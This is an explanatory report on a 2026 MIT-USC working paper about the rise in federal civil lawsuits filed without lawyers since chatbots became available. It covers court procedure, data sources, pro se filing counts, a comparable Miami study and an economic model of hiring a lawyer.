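# The MIT-USC study of AI and federal lawsuits filed without a lawyer

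## Suing in federal court without a lawyer, and what the study reported

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026), by Anand Shah and Joshua Levy, is a working paper about what has happened in the United States federal courts since the public gained access to chatbots that can draft legal papers. Shah and Levy are doctoral students, Shah at the MIT Sloan School of Management and Levy in economics at the University of Southern California. They studied civil lawsuits, which are disputes over money, rights or official decisions rather than crimes. They focused on cases in which someone appears *pro se* (Latin for "on one's own behalf"), meaning without a lawyer.

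The study reported three findings. Pro se cases, excluding those filed by prisoners, rose from a steady 11% or so of federal civil cases to 16.8% in fiscal year 2025, and their yearly number nearly doubled. These cases end no sooner than they used to, and by the second quarter of 2025, the number of filings, orders and other recorded events in their first 180 days had risen 158% per court. In a random sample of 1,600 complaints, the documents that open lawsuits, a commercial AI-text detector flagged one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022 and 18% of those from early 2026.

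Many press reports take their "one in five" from that last figure, which is easy to misread because the sample mixes complaints by lawyers with complaints by people who had none. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, a critical commentary, mistakenly describes all 1,600 as the work of self-represented people. Shah and Levy did not measure how many pro se complaints contain AI-written text. They claim that the timing of the rise in filings is hard to explain without AI, but not that they have shown AI caused the rise.

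Shah and Levy's paper is dated March 20, 2026 on SSRN, a website where scholars post drafts. The law professor Eugene Volokh posted the abstract on a blog on April 28, in *Apparent Surge in Self-Represented Litigation Using AI* (2026). The paper received wide attention only after The New York Times ran a story on AI in the courts on May 25. Two days later, Bloomberg Law's *Wake Up Call* (2026) reported the findings to lawyers, with a warning that they had not yet been peer reviewed. The Washington Post, NPR and The Economist also covered the work, according to the Berkman Klein Center's profile of Shah.

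No revised version seems to have appeared since the first draft in March. Shah's web page lists the study as a working paper, and Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, a summer report for which both authors gave interviews, uses the March figures. The authors acknowledge at least one gap in the data on case activity for late 2024, mostly in cases with lawyers, and say they are working to fill it.

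### The right to appear alone

Section 35 of the Judiciary Act of 1789 gave people the right to represent themselves in federal court. The Act became law on September 24, one day before Congress proposed the Bill of Rights to the states. A criminal defendant who faces prison and cannot pay for a lawyer gets one at public expense. In civil cases, as Colbert (2026) points out in *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs*, there is no such right, and most people on low or moderate incomes cannot afford to hire a lawyer.

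Most Americans who go to court alone do so in a state or local court. Those courts handle more than 90% of civil litigation, including most evictions, divorces and debt claims, and their rules are simpler. The 94 federal district courts, the trial courts of the federal system, mainly hear civil cases that arise under federal law and disputes between citizens of different states over more than $75,000. Shah and Levy call the federal courts the hardest test for a person without a lawyer, because the fees, procedural demands and stakes are higher. They infer that AI probably has a larger effect in state courts. That is plausible, but their paper includes no state court results, though they say they have begun to extend the analysis to those courts.

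### One case, from complaint to judgment

Suppose a warehouse worker believes her employer fired her because of her race. Federal law forbids that, so a federal court can hear the case. She must first complain to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that enforces the law. Once the agency sends her a notice of her right to sue, she has 90 days to file.

In her complaint, she has to explain why the court has power over the dispute, which law the employer broke, what happened, and what she wants the court to order. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts publishes fill-in forms for people without a lawyer, including one for employment discrimination. She also marks a nature-of-suit code on a cover sheet. This number, 442 for her case, records the subject of the lawsuit, and researchers later use it to sort cases.

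Filing a federal lawsuit costs $405, made up of a $350 filing fee and a $55 administrative fee, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of New York's *Notice Regarding Fee Changes* (2023). Shah and Levy put the total at about twice the median fee in state courts. It may have just risen to $411. A schedule from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana shows the administrative fee increasing to $61 on December 1, 2026, but Fix the Court, a group that campaigns for more open courts, said in *Judiciary Voted in March to Increase Filing Fees* (2026) that the total would stay at $405.

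If the worker cannot pay, she can apply for a fee waiver, known as *in forma pauperis* status, by swearing to her income, savings and debts. If a judge grants it, she can file without paying the $350 in advance, and she is exempt from the administrative fee altogether under the U.S. Courts' *District Court Miscellaneous Fee Schedule*.

When the filing fee is waived, the judge must by statute dismiss the case if the judge finds that it is frivolous or malicious, states no valid legal claim, or seeks damages from someone the law shields from paying them. Judges usually do this screening before the other side receives the complaint. A weak case can therefore end without any response from the employer, but a judge or a court employee still has to read it. Cases in which the plaintiff pays the fee generally don't go through this mandatory screening.

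Once the employer has formally received the complaint, it normally has 21 days to respond. Its lawyers can answer the allegations one by one, or they can file a motion to dismiss, arguing that the case should end because the complaint is legally inadequate. To rule on the motion, the judge assumes that the worker's unproven factual statements are true and decides whether they would give her a case.

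Two Supreme Court decisions govern how much detail a complaint must contain. For fifty years before them, judges were supposed to dismiss a complaint only if no facts the plaintiff could prove would entitle her to win. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone customers accused the regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territory. Their main evidence was that the companies had stayed out. The Court held that this was not enough, since each company might have made the same choice by itself. A complaint, it ruled, needs facts that make the claim plausible. *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), brought by a Pakistani man whom the government had detained after the September 11 attacks, extended the rule to federal civil cases generally and turned it into two steps. The judge first sets aside statements that merely assert a legal conclusion, then considers whether the remaining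 facts support a reasonable inference that the defendant broke the law. The inference need not be probable, but it must be more than merely possible.

The worker's statement that "my employer discriminated against me" therefore counts for almost nothing by itself. Her complaint is much stronger if she adds that her supervisor made remarks about her race and that white colleagues with the same attendance record kept their jobs. Most state courts require less detail under a standard called notice pleading, which only requires a complaint to tell the other side what the dispute is about.

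However, judges must hold papers filed without a lawyer to a looser standard than those written by lawyers. The Supreme Court told them to do so in *Haines v. Kerner* (1972), a case that an Illinois prisoner had brought without a lawyer, and repeated the instruction in 2007, two weeks after *Twombly*. A judge who reads the worker's complaint this way will overlook a wrong label or a missing citation, and will often let her file a corrected version, but will not supply facts that she left out. Together, the two rules make work for the court, because someone has to search a confused document for a claim that might be plausible. Shah and Levy give this as one reason why pro se cases have long taken up a disproportionate share of judges' attention, since the court ends up doing part of a lawyer's job of explaining procedure and framing the argument.

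If the case survives, discovery begins. Each side can demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony from the other. The worker might ask for the personnel files of the colleagues who kept their jobs and question her supervisor under oath, and she has to meet the employer's demands too. This stage can take many months, and a fee waiver does not normally cover its costs, such as a transcript of the supervisor's testimony. Afterwards the employer will probably ask for summary judgment, which is a ruling without a trial, arguing that the evidence leaves no real factual dispute. The case goes to trial, before a jury or the judge alone, only if the judge refuses. The two sides can settle at any point.

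The clerk records every step as a numbered entry on the docket, the official log of the case. The complaint is nearly always entry number one. A motion, a response to it and the judge's order each add another entry. Shah and Levy counted these entries.

### The justice gap

*How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (Kim, 2026) describes the stacks of papers that people without lawyers send to Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado. Magistrate judges assist district judges and handle much of the early work in a case. Many of the people who file these papers cannot afford a lawyer, and others have cases too weak or too small to interest one.

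The amount at stake matters because a lawyer who works for a share of the winnings needs them to be large enough to justify the work. In *Lawyers' Monopoly and the Promises of AI*, Bibas (2025), a sitting federal appeals judge, puts the threshold at around $50,000. In his view, the American system works for disputes above that amount, but many more disputes fall below it, where a lawyer would cost too much to be worth hiring even for a good claim.

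The "justice gap" is the difference between the civil legal help that people with low incomes need and the help they get. The standard figures come from the Legal Services Corporation, the nonprofit through which Congress funds legal aid. Its 2022 report, *The Justice Gap*, found that 74% of low-income households had faced at least one civil legal problem in the previous year. Low-income Americans got no legal help or not enough for 92% of the problems that affected them substantially.

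Most of those problems concern housing, health care, debt, benefits or family matters, and many never reach any court. A rise of some thousands of federal lawsuits a year is small compared with that need. The rise could mean that some people with good claims now get a hearing they would once have gone without, or that the courts are receiving more of the cases lawyers used to turn away for good reason, but it is impossible to tell which from the number of filings.

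### Where the numbers come from

Shah and Levy drew on four sets of records. The most important is the Integrated Database of the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency. It has one record per case, showing the district, start and end dates, nature-of-suit code, outcome, and whether both sides had lawyers, the plaintiff had none, the defendant had none, or neither side had one. The study counts any of the last three as a "pro se case", so the total includes some cases in which the person without a lawyer was sued and did not choose to be in court. The data files for fiscal years 2005 to 2025 contain about 3.7 million cases with usable start and end dates. A federal fiscal year runs from October to September, so ChatGPT's release in November 2022 fell early in fiscal 2023.

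Table C-13, which the Administrative Office publishes every year, is much less detailed. It gives the number of civil filings in each district, with and without lawyers, but no information on individual cases. Shah and Levy used it mainly to check that the rise also appears in a second source.

To study what happens inside a case, the researchers used PACER, the federal courts' electronic record system. PACER charges the public 10 cents a page, rising to 12 cents in January 2027, but light users pay nothing, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of North Dakota's *Temporary Fee Increase Effective January 1, 2027* (2026). The researchers obtained basic information on 46 million docket entries, but not the documents themselves. Only 54 of the 94 districts supply a complete feed. In those districts, the researchers matched 99.8% of the underlying cases, which they estimate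 covers about 80% of pro se filings by non-prisoners.

The complaints run through the AI detector came from RECAP, a free archive on the website CourtListener. When someone with the RECAP browser extension opens a document on PACER, the extension adds a copy to the archive. Most people who install it are lawyers, journalists and researchers, and the archive holds the documents they happened to look up. Complaints by people without lawyers are scarcer there than in the courts' own records.

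Shah and Levy left out two large groups of cases. The first is prisoners' suits, including petitions that challenge a conviction or sentence. Prisoners sue under separate rules and for different reasons. According to TechSpot, they also bring most of the pro se cases in federal court, so including them would make it hard to see a change among everyone else. Excluding them also explains why much higher percentages circulate elsewhere. The ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* puts the pro se share at about a third, but that figure covers all new federal civil suits and appeals, including those filed by prisoners.

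The second group is organized mass litigation, in which thousands of people sue over the same product and the courts gather their cases before one judge. One such litigation can distort the national count. In fiscal year 2020, the Northern District of Florida recorded 196,000 pro se filings, more than 1,400 times its usual number and over eight times the national total in an average year before ChatGPT. If Shah and Levy had included those filings, the national count would have shown a huge surge in 2020, and the rise after 2022 would have looked like a return to normal.

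## How many more people are suing without a lawyer

Between fiscal 2005 and fiscal 2022, the federal district courts received an average of 23,210 pro se civil cases a year, not counting prisoners' cases. They received 27,370 in fiscal 2023, 31,478 in 2024 and 41,490 in 2025. The 2025 figure is 79% higher than the earlier average, an increase Shah and Levy describe as almost double.

"Nearly doubled" better describes the increase in a narrower group of cases, those in which only the plaintiff lacked a lawyer. These averaged 19,705 a year from fiscal 2015 to 2022 and reached 39,167 in 2025, or 1.99 times that average.

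The pro se share of civil cases rose from about 11% to 16.8%. That is roughly 1.5 times the earlier share, not nearly double. The share grew more slowly than the number of pro se cases because the total number of non-prisoner cases also rose, and in 2025 was 14.4% above its earlier average.

The 11% that the ABA Journal gives as the figure from five years ago is a long-run level. In *(Un)Changing Rates of Pro Se Litigation in Federal Court*, Gough and Taylor Poppe (2020) used official records of all federal civil cases filed between 1999 and 2018 and found a non-prisoner pro se rate of around 11% across the two decades.

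These numbers count cases, and one person can file several. Shah and Levy have only surnames in their records, so they can't easily tell one Smith from another. They say an early analysis, which they left out of the paper, suggests that people who already sued without lawyers are now doing so more often, but that this effect is small compared with that of new filers.

### Plaintiffs and defendants

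A rise in pro se cases could come from more plaintiffs or more defendants going without a lawyer. Shah and Levy used the Integrated Database to separate the two.

Cases in which only the defendant had no lawyer fell 16%, from an average of 4,650 a year in fiscal 2015 to 2022 to 3,896 in 2025. Cases with no lawyer on either side rose from 775 to 1,081. Across all three groups, pro se cases rose by 19,014, from 25,130 a year to 44,144. The change was almost entirely in people who start lawsuits. Cases in which only the plaintiff had no lawyer grew by 19,462, more than the total increase, because defendant-only cases fell.

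### Checking the counts against the official table

The annual totals come from Table C-13, which is public, so anyone can check them. U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Civil Pro Se and Non-Pro Se Filings, by District* lists 41,788 non-prisoner pro se cases for fiscal 2025. That total includes 298 from the Northern District of Florida, which Shah and Levy leave out. Subtracting them leaves 41,490. The same subtraction reproduces the study's figures for 2023 and 2024.

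The exclusion still matters well after 2020. The U.S. Courts table for fiscal 2024 lists 54,675 pro se cases nationwide, 23,197 of them in the Northern District of Florida. In 2025, pro se filings rose by 32% in the other 93 districts, but the raw national total fell by 24%.

The Florida cases probably also inflated an earlier estimate. Michalski (2022), an article in the *Wake Forest Law Review*, used Table C-13 to calculate that more than a quarter of non-prisoner civil cases in recent years were pro se, over twice the usual share.

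The case-level data support dropping the whole district, though the method is blunt. When Shah and Levy removed individual mass-litigation cases from their count in the Integrated Database, the Northern District of Florida had 235 pro se cases in 2020, compared with 196,000 in Table C-13. Dropping the district barely changes the national share for 2025, which is 16.7% with the district included.

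All figures in the table below exclude prisoners' cases. The first three columns of figures come from Table C-13, without the Northern District of Florida, and the last comes from the Integrated Database.

| Fiscal year | Pro se cases | Cases with lawyers | Pro se share | Pro se share, Integrated Database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average before ChatGPT | 23,210 | about 193,000 | 10.7% | roughly 14% |
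| 2022 | 22,322 | 170,018 | 11.6% | 14.1% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 213,506 | 11.4% | 14.9% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 185,687 | 14.5% | 17.1% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 205,890 | 16.8% | 19.9% |

### Why 16.8% and 19.9% both appear

By 2025, the share had risen by nearly the same amount in both sources, a little under six percentage points, from about 11% in Table C-13 and about 14% in the Integrated Database. Comparing the 11% from Table C-13 with the 19.9% from the Integrated Database would make the rise look like nine points.

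Most of the gap comes from the total number of cases in each source. Shah and Levy removed mass litigation in every district from the Integrated Database, but for Table C-13 they only dropped the Northern District of Florida. Mass-litigation cases in other districts therefore stay in the table's total, and because most of those cases have lawyers, they lower the pro se share. For 2025, Table C-13 without that district has 247,380 cases. The Integrated Database sample has about 221,600, judging by its pro se count and share.

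The pro se counts also differ, 44,144 against 41,490. Immigration detainees probably explain part of this. A detainee can file a habeas corpus petition, which asks a federal court to review the detention. *U.S. District Courts––Civil Cases Commenced, by Nature of Suit and District*, published by U.S. Courts, counts these petitions as prisoner cases, and Table C-13 presumably does the same. Shah and Levy list them among the case types they analyzed, although they also write that they excluded petitions under the statute that detainees normally use. The courts received 2,305 such petitions in fiscal 2025 in cases involving the US government. About 55% were pro se in the years before ChatGPT. If that rate still held, pro se detainee petitions would account for roughly 1,260 of the 2,654 extra cases.

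Shah and Levy give three sizes for the whole dataset without reconciling them: more than 4.5 million cases in their abstract, roughly 4.6 million in their introduction and about 3.7 million in their data section. The first two are probably the same total rounded differently, since the yearly totals in Table C-13, without the Northern District of Florida, add up to about 4.6 million for fiscal 2005 to 2025. The 3.7 million (3,724,561 in the appendix charts) is what remains in the Integrated Database after prisoners' cases and mass litigation in every district are removed.

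Shah and Levy describe those 3.7 million as cases with valid start and end dates, which would exclude pending cases. But the filing counts must include pending cases, because the Integrated Database count for 2025 is higher than the official one even though many cases filed that year had not ended when the data stopped.

### Why the share stood still in 2023

Pro se filings rose 23% in fiscal 2023, the year ChatGPT came out, but their share of all cases fell from 11.6% to 11.4%. Shah and Levy note that the share was flat but don't explain why.

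Cases with lawyers rose even faster that year, by 26%, from 170,018 in the U.S. Courts table for 2022 to 213,506 in the table for 2023. Three districts (New Jersey, Southern Florida and Northern Illinois) accounted for 34,714 of the 43,488 additional cases, or 80%. In Southern Florida, cases with lawyers went from 6,956 to 19,698, then fell to 6,762 the year after. Ordinary lawsuits don't rise and fall that sharply, so the surge was very probably mass litigation.

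In the Integrated Database, which excludes mass litigation, the pro se share began to rise in 2023, from 14.1% to 14.9%.

Changes in the number of cases with lawyers hid the rise in pro se cases in 2023 and exaggerated it in 2024, when cases with lawyers fell by nearly 28,000. Had they stayed at their 2023 level, the pro se share in Table C-13 would have been 12.8% in 2024 instead of 14.5%, so their fall accounted for about half of that year's jump in the share. The counts are therefore a better guide than the shares to year-to-year changes.

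### Did the number of cases with lawyers stay flat?

Shah and Levy report that pro se cases made up 59% of the growth in civil filings. There were 31,170 more cases in 2025 than in an average year before ChatGPT, and pro se cases accounted for 18,280 of the increase. They also say that the number of cases with lawyers was essentially constant. Taken literally, that conflicts with the 59% figure, because pro se cases would then have made up all of the growth.

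The other 12,890 additional cases had lawyers, an increase of 6.7% over an average of about 193,000 a year. That is small next to the 79% increase in cases without lawyers, so "essentially constant" is a fair description of the rate of growth. But cases with lawyers are so much more numerous that they still account for 41% of the additional cases.

The 59% also depends heavily on the starting year. Compared with fiscal 2022 alone, the last full year before ChatGPT, pro se cases in 2025 were up by 19,168 and cases with lawyers by 35,872, so pro se cases made up only 35% of the growth. Compared with 2023, cases with lawyers fell, and pro se cases rose by more than twice as much as the total.

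New Jersey, South Carolina and Northern Illinois account for 76% of the increase in cases with lawyers since 2022, and mass litigation is again the likely cause. It is hard to tell from Table C-13 whether lawyers are filing more ordinary lawsuits or fewer. The pro se increase varies much less with the baseline, at 18,280 cases over the long-run average and 19,168 over 2022, so it is the better number to quote.

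Shah and Levy offer two possible explanations for why the number of cases with lawyers did not fall. The additional pro se plaintiffs may be people who would otherwise not have sued, or some of them may have given up on hiring a lawyer while new clients took their place. The totals are consistent with both explanations, and probably some of each has happened.

### Where the increase happened

The national rise is spread across many districts. The Central District of California, which includes Los Angeles, had the biggest increase since 2022 in Table C-13, from 1,290 pro se cases to 2,568. That is about 7% of the national increase. The Northern District of Georgia was close behind, rising from 756 to 2,001.

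Shah and Levy compared the 2025 pro se count in each state and federal district with its highest annual count before ChatGPT, a stricter test than comparing it with the average. All but six states exceeded their old peak. Of the 94 districts, 14 fell below their old peak, including Western Louisiana (down 66%) and Southern Illinois (down 58%).

The increase was most extreme in Vermont, whose federal court had 51 pro se cases in fiscal 2022, 1,121 in 2024 and 1,018 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from people suing over delays in their immigration applications. Excluding Vermont lowers the national pro se share for 2025 in the Integrated Database only from 19.9% to 19.6%.

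If the national increase over the pre-ChatGPT average were spread evenly, each district would get just under 200 more cases a year. The burden on a court depends on how many judges it has and how much work each case takes.

### The Miami study

A second study, *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), from the University of Miami School of Law, found much the same rise in about 2.8 million civil filings from fiscal 2008 to 2025. The agreement between the studies shows that the rise doesn't depend on one research team's choices about which cases to keep. It doesn't independently confirm that the courts recorded the cases correctly, because both studies use the Integrated Database.

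Cohen-Sasson made several of those choices differently. Cohen-Sasson's study counts a case as pro se only if the plaintiff has no lawyer, whether or not the defendant has one. It leaves out prisoners' petitions and filings of unknown type. It also splits the data at ChatGPT's release date, November 30, 2022, whereas Shah and Levy mostly compare fiscal years.

By this measure, the pro se share rose from 11.33% before the release to 16.94% after it. The second figure is close to Shah and Levy's 16.8% only by coincidence. Cohen-Sasson's figure is an average over nearly three years and covers only plaintiffs, while Shah and Levy's is for 2025 alone and includes defendants. In a closer comparison, the share rose from 13.06% in the last four quarters before the release to 19.59% in the last four quarters of the data. It reached 22.3% in the final quarter, July to September 2025, though a single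 quarter is weak evidence of a trend.

In these counts, the average number of pro se filings per quarter rose 54.7%, from 4,152 to 6,423. This is a smaller rise than Shah and Levy's "nearly doubled", largely because their phrase describes the level filings had reached by 2025, while the later average here includes the first year after ChatGPT's release, when growth was still modest. Averaged in the same way, Shah and Levy's annual totals for 2023, 2024 and 2025 come to 33,446, only 44% above their earlier mean.

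Filings with lawyers fell 3.2% in the Miami data, from 31,654 a quarter to 30,637. Cohen-Sasson does not take this as clear evidence that people are replacing lawyers with chatbots. In civil rights cases, filings with and without lawyers both rose. In the category called "other statutory", which covers claims under a range of federal laws, filings with lawyers were already falling before November 2022. Shah and Levy found a 6.7% rise in filings with lawyers, but the two studies compare different years and treat mass litigation differently. Both changes are much smaller than the change in pro se filings.

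The Miami study also covers the text of complaints. Cohen-Sasson used CourtListener, the site that hosts the RECAP archive, to collect 12,842 pro se complaints filed from fiscal 2018 to 2025. All are civil rights or other statutory cases, the categories where the pro se share rose most, which together make up about 37% of the filings studied. Cohen-Sasson matched 12,451 of the complaints, or 97%, to their records in the Integrated Database, so that their wording can be compared with what happened to each case. Of the matched cases, 7,284 date from before ChatGPT's release and 5,167 from after it.

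The study separates complaints written on a court's fill-in form from those that people drafted freely. People are more likely to paste a whole chatbot-written document into a free-form complaint, and signs of AI use are easier to find there because a form's standard wording dilutes them. So if AI is changing how people write complaints, the change should be larger in the free-form group. Cohen-Sasson calls the forms a "quasi-control group" because people may use AI to fill those in too.

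### After September 2025

The courts do not yet seem to have published a count of pro se cases for fiscal 2026, which ended on September 30, 2026. In late November, the only tables for the full year in U.S. Courts' *Caseload Statistics Data Tables* were about bankruptcy. U.S. Courts' *Civil*, which lists statistics on civil cases, includes tables for the periods ending in December 2025, March 2026 and June 2026, but none that separates pro se cases from the rest.

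Total civil filings have risen quickly. The courts received 303,563 civil cases in fiscal 2025, including prisoners' cases, a 4% increase according to U.S. Courts. They received 339,892 in the 12 months to March 31, 2026, 12% more than in fiscal 2025, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile*.

Not all of that increase comes from people suing without lawyers. The US government was the defendant in 36.9% of civil filings in March 2026, according to *Civil Filings for March 2026* by TRAC, a research group that tracks federal records. In fiscal 2025 the share was about 15%. Habeas petitions from immigration detainees probably account for much of the change. In Colorado, Chief Magistrate Judge Scott Varholak expects civil filings to double to 7,000 in 2026 and blames both those petitions and AI-assisted pro se suits, according to The Denver Focal's *Colorado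 Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026).

The surge in detainee petitions will also complicate any update of the two shares. If Table C-13 counts those petitions as prisoner cases, the surge should have little effect on its non-prisoner share. Shah and Levy's Integrated Database sample includes the petitions, so its share could rise or fall in 2026 depending on how many detainees have lawyers, even if nothing changes among other litigants.

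## Which kinds of lawsuit grew, and a model of why

Pro se cases grew much more in some areas of law than in others, as Shah and Levy expected. A chatbot can draft a complaint at almost no cost, but a patent or securities fraud case also needs months of discovery, contested motions and expert witnesses. They reasoned that if AI is behind the rise, it should be largest where writing the first document is most of the work, as in many civil rights and consumer credit cases. They set out a short economic model of a person's decision to sue, then sorted federal lawsuits into two groups to test this prediction.

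### Hiring a lawyer, suing alone or not suing

The model adapts the economist Gary Becker's 1965 model of home production, meaning the things people make for themselves instead of buying. Here the product is legal work, which people can buy from a lawyer or do themselves.

Someone with a possible claim has three options:

- Not suing is worth zero.
- Suing with a lawyer is worth R − p, where R is what the person expects to get from the case with a lawyer and p is the lawyer's price.
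- Suing alone is worth S − c, where S is what the person expects to get without a lawyer and c is the cost of their own time and effort.

More effort improves the expected result, but each extra hour helps less and costs more than the one before. The model assumes that people choose the amount of effort that maximizes S − c. They sue if at least one way of suing is worth zero or more, and they choose the way that is worth more.

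The value of a lawyer to this person is V = R − S + c, where R − S is the improvement in the expected result and c is the effort the lawyer saves. A person who sues hires a lawyer if V is at least as high as the price p. AI raises S, because the person can produce better documents, and lowers c, because the work takes less effort. Both changes reduce V, and Shah and Levy call the total reduction *a*.

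The figures below are invented. They describe a worker with a claim against an employer.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected result with a lawyer (R) | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Lawyer's price (p) | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Worth of suing with a lawyer (R − p) | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Expected result alone (S) | $7,000 | $8,000 |
| Cost of the worker's effort (c) | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| Worth of suing alone (S − c) | $4,000 | $7,000 |
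| Value of a lawyer (V) | $12,000 | $9,000 |

Before AI, the worker hires a lawyer because that leaves the worker with $6,000 after the lawyer's fee, compared with $4,000 from suing alone. AI reduces the value a lawyer adds from $12,000 to $9,000, which is less than the $10,000 fee, so the worker sues alone.

The pro se share depends on how V varies among the people who sue. Shah and Levy write F(p) for the fraction who value a lawyer at less than the price, p. These people go without one, so F(p) is the pro se share before AI. When V falls by a for everyone, the people whose V was between p and p + a also go without a lawyer, so the share rises by F(p + a) − F(p). If a is small, the rise is roughly a·f(p), where f(p) is the density of people at the price, or the fraction per dollar whose V is very close to p.

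Suppose a lawyer costs $10,000 and 1,000 people sue over their jobs. The 200 who value a lawyer at less than that sue without one, so the pro se share is 20%. Suppose also that 40 people fall in each $1,000 band just above the price. If AI lowers the value they place on a lawyer by $3,000, another 120 people sue without one, and the share rises by 12 points to 32%. In another area of law with the same number of people suing and the same starting share, but only 10 people in each band, the same AI tool would raise the share by three points.

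### People who would not have sued at all

The a·f(p) formula assumes that the same people sue before and after AI. It counts those who switch from using a lawyer to suing alone, and each switch reduces the number of cases with lawyers by one.

AI could also bring in new plaintiffs. Suppose a coworker with a smaller claim expects to get $8,000 with a lawyer, less than the $10,000 a lawyer costs. Suing alone, the coworker expects to get $2,000 but would spend $3,000 worth of effort, so the coworker doesn't sue. If AI raises the expected result of suing alone to $3,000 and cuts the effort to $1,000, the coworker comes out $2,000 ahead and files. If 100 people like this joined the 1,000 in the example, the pro se share would be 38% instead of 32%.

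Shah and Levy say their model allows for both groups, which they call "switchers" and "entrants". Their decision rule does, but their formula leaves out entrants, who may well be the larger group, since the number of cases with lawyers has changed little nationally.

The model also leaves out AI's benefits to lawyers, which Shah and Levy argue are smaller because lawyers could already write adequate documents. People may also learn from a chatbot that they have a legal claim. Shah and Levy include this effect in the expected result but do not study it separately.

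### "Simple" and "complex" lawsuits

Nobody can observe V directly, so Shah and Levy used the percentage of cases that were pro se before AI, in fiscal 2015 to 2022, as a guide. They ranked 86 nature-of-suit codes by this percentage and split the list so that each part held about half of all cases. They call the 48 codes with higher percentages "simple" and the 38 with lower percentages "complex".

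The simple group includes other civil rights cases (51% pro se), foreclosure (31%) and employment (18%). The complex group includes insurance (5%), product liability (4%) and patents (3%).

The split between simple and complex cases shows how often people had already decided that a lawyer wasn't worth the price. Shah and Levy say it does not measure how difficult the law is. Racketeering suits, 31% of which were pro se, count as simple, and so do antitrust suits, at 10%. Car accident cases, at 3%, count as complex, perhaps because lawyers readily take them for a share of the winnings. The two groups hardly differ near the dividing line. Consumer credit cases, which count as simple, were 9.2% pro se, while naturalization cases, which count as complex, were 9.0%.

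The researchers checked whether simple and complex cases also differ in the work that filing requires. About 94% of simple cases begin with an original complaint, in which the plaintiff describes what happened and asks for a remedy. Among complex cases, 30% are reviews or petitions, such as Social Security appeals, in which the plaintiff typically has to find a legal error in an existing record. The federal courts publish fill-in complaint forms for areas of law that make up 63% of simple cases and none of the complex ones.

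That last contrast is overstated. Shah and Levy note that the courts have a form for wage-and-hour claims, but they don't count the code for those claims as having one. Including it would raise the figure for complex cases from zero to about 8%. The forms also complicate the argument, because a person who already had a free form to fill in gains less from a chatbot's drafting help.

### How much each group changed

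About 23% of simple cases and 5% of complex cases were pro se in fiscal 2015 to 2022, based on the shares and case numbers that Shah and Levy list for each code. By fiscal 2025, these shares had risen to 31% and 7%, according to an appendix chart that puts three more codes in the simple group.

Shah and Levy say the complex categories saw no increase. Both shares did rise, though, by only a few percentage points but by roughly a third relative to their starting levels.

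The number of cases also grew in both groups. Dividing Shah and Levy's figures for docket entries per court by their figures for entries per case gives the number of pro se cases per court. In simple areas of law, that number rose 88%, from about 49 a quarter before AI to 92 in the second quarter of 2025. In complex areas, it rose 80%, from 12 to about 22. These figures cover only the 54 districts with full docket data. If Vermont is one of them, its unusual surge of immigration suits could account for nearly half of the increase in complex areas, and growth in those areas elsewhere would be closer to 40%.

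Simple cases still make up about four-fifths of the additional pro se cases in these figures, so Shah and Levy are right about where most of the new work for courts is. But this is weaker evidence for their explanation than it looks, because anything that increased pro se filings by the same percentage in every area of law would add more cases, and more percentage points, where the pro se share was already high. A related objection in Georgetown Law's critique is that the two groups of cases involve people with different incomes.

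Shah and Levy repeated the split at several other dividing lines and found a clear gap each time. In the narrowest version, the 23 codes with the highest earlier pro se shares reached 51% in 2025, compared with 11% for the rest. But ranking areas of law by their past pro se share guarantees a gap between the top and the bottom, so the AI explanation depends on how much each side changed.

The model also doesn't predict that areas with a high past share should change most. The past share is F(p), the fraction of people already below the price, while the rise depends on f(p), the number close to it. In the invented example, both areas of law started at 20%, but one rose four times as much as the other. To predict a larger rise in simple cases, Shah and Levy need to assume that more people are near the price in those cases, or that AI reduces the value of a lawyer by more. Their argument about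 document drafting supports the second assumption, but the formula uses the same a for every kind of case, and Shah and Levy measure neither quantity.

### Immigration detainees in the "simple" group

Habeas petitions from immigration detainees, code 463, are in the simple group because 55% of them were pro se before AI. They have since surged because of immigration enforcement. Bloomberg Law's *Immigrant Bids for Detention Release Jumped Over 400% Last Year* (2026) reported 2,305 petitions in fiscal 2025, up from 432 the year before. If these petitions accounted for much of the growth in simple cases, comparing the simple group with the rest would be weak evidence about AI.

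These petitions explain little of the rise in pro se cases. The Integrated Database recorded an average of about 1,200 of them a year in fiscal 2015 to 2022, roughly 650 of them pro se. Even if every petition in 2025 had been pro se, the increase would be about 1,650 cases, less than 9% of the total rise. If 55% of the petitions were still pro se, removing the code would lower the simple group's 2025 share by about half a percentage point.

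The true effect is probably smaller still, because lawyers seem to have filed many of the additional petitions. U.S. Courts' *Table C-13* (2025) lists 4,210 prisoner petitions with lawyers in fiscal 2024, and the fiscal 2025 edition lists 5,598. That is an increase of 1,388, while detainee petitions rose by 1,873.

The 16.8% national share excludes detainee petitions. The 53,781 prisoner petitions in U.S. Courts' *Table C-13* for fiscal 2025 match the prisoner columns in its *Table C-3* only if those columns include detainee petitions.

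The code could badly distort the split for fiscal 2026. Detainees filed 31,357 petitions between October 2025 and March 2026, as Panthi reported in *31,357 Immigrants File Habeas Petitions to Challenge ICE Detention Over Six Months* (2026). The simple group had only about 120,000 cases in all of fiscal 2025. TRAC describes major campaigns by immigrant rights lawyers to file these petitions, and petitions filed by lawyers could lower the simple group's pro se share. An update covering fiscal 2026 should leave the code out.

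### Results by area of law in the Miami study

Cohen-Sasson used broader categories and did not sort them by their past pro se share. The table shows the change in the percentage of cases in which the plaintiff had no lawyer, from the years before ChatGPT's release to the years after.

| Category | Change in pro se share (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Other statutory | +8.28 |
| Civil rights | +7.44 |
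| Real property | +7.23 |
| Torts (injuries and other wrongs) | +5.23 |
| Tax | +4.67 |
| Contract | +3.28 |
| Forfeiture and penalty | +1.08 |
| Labor | +0.61 |
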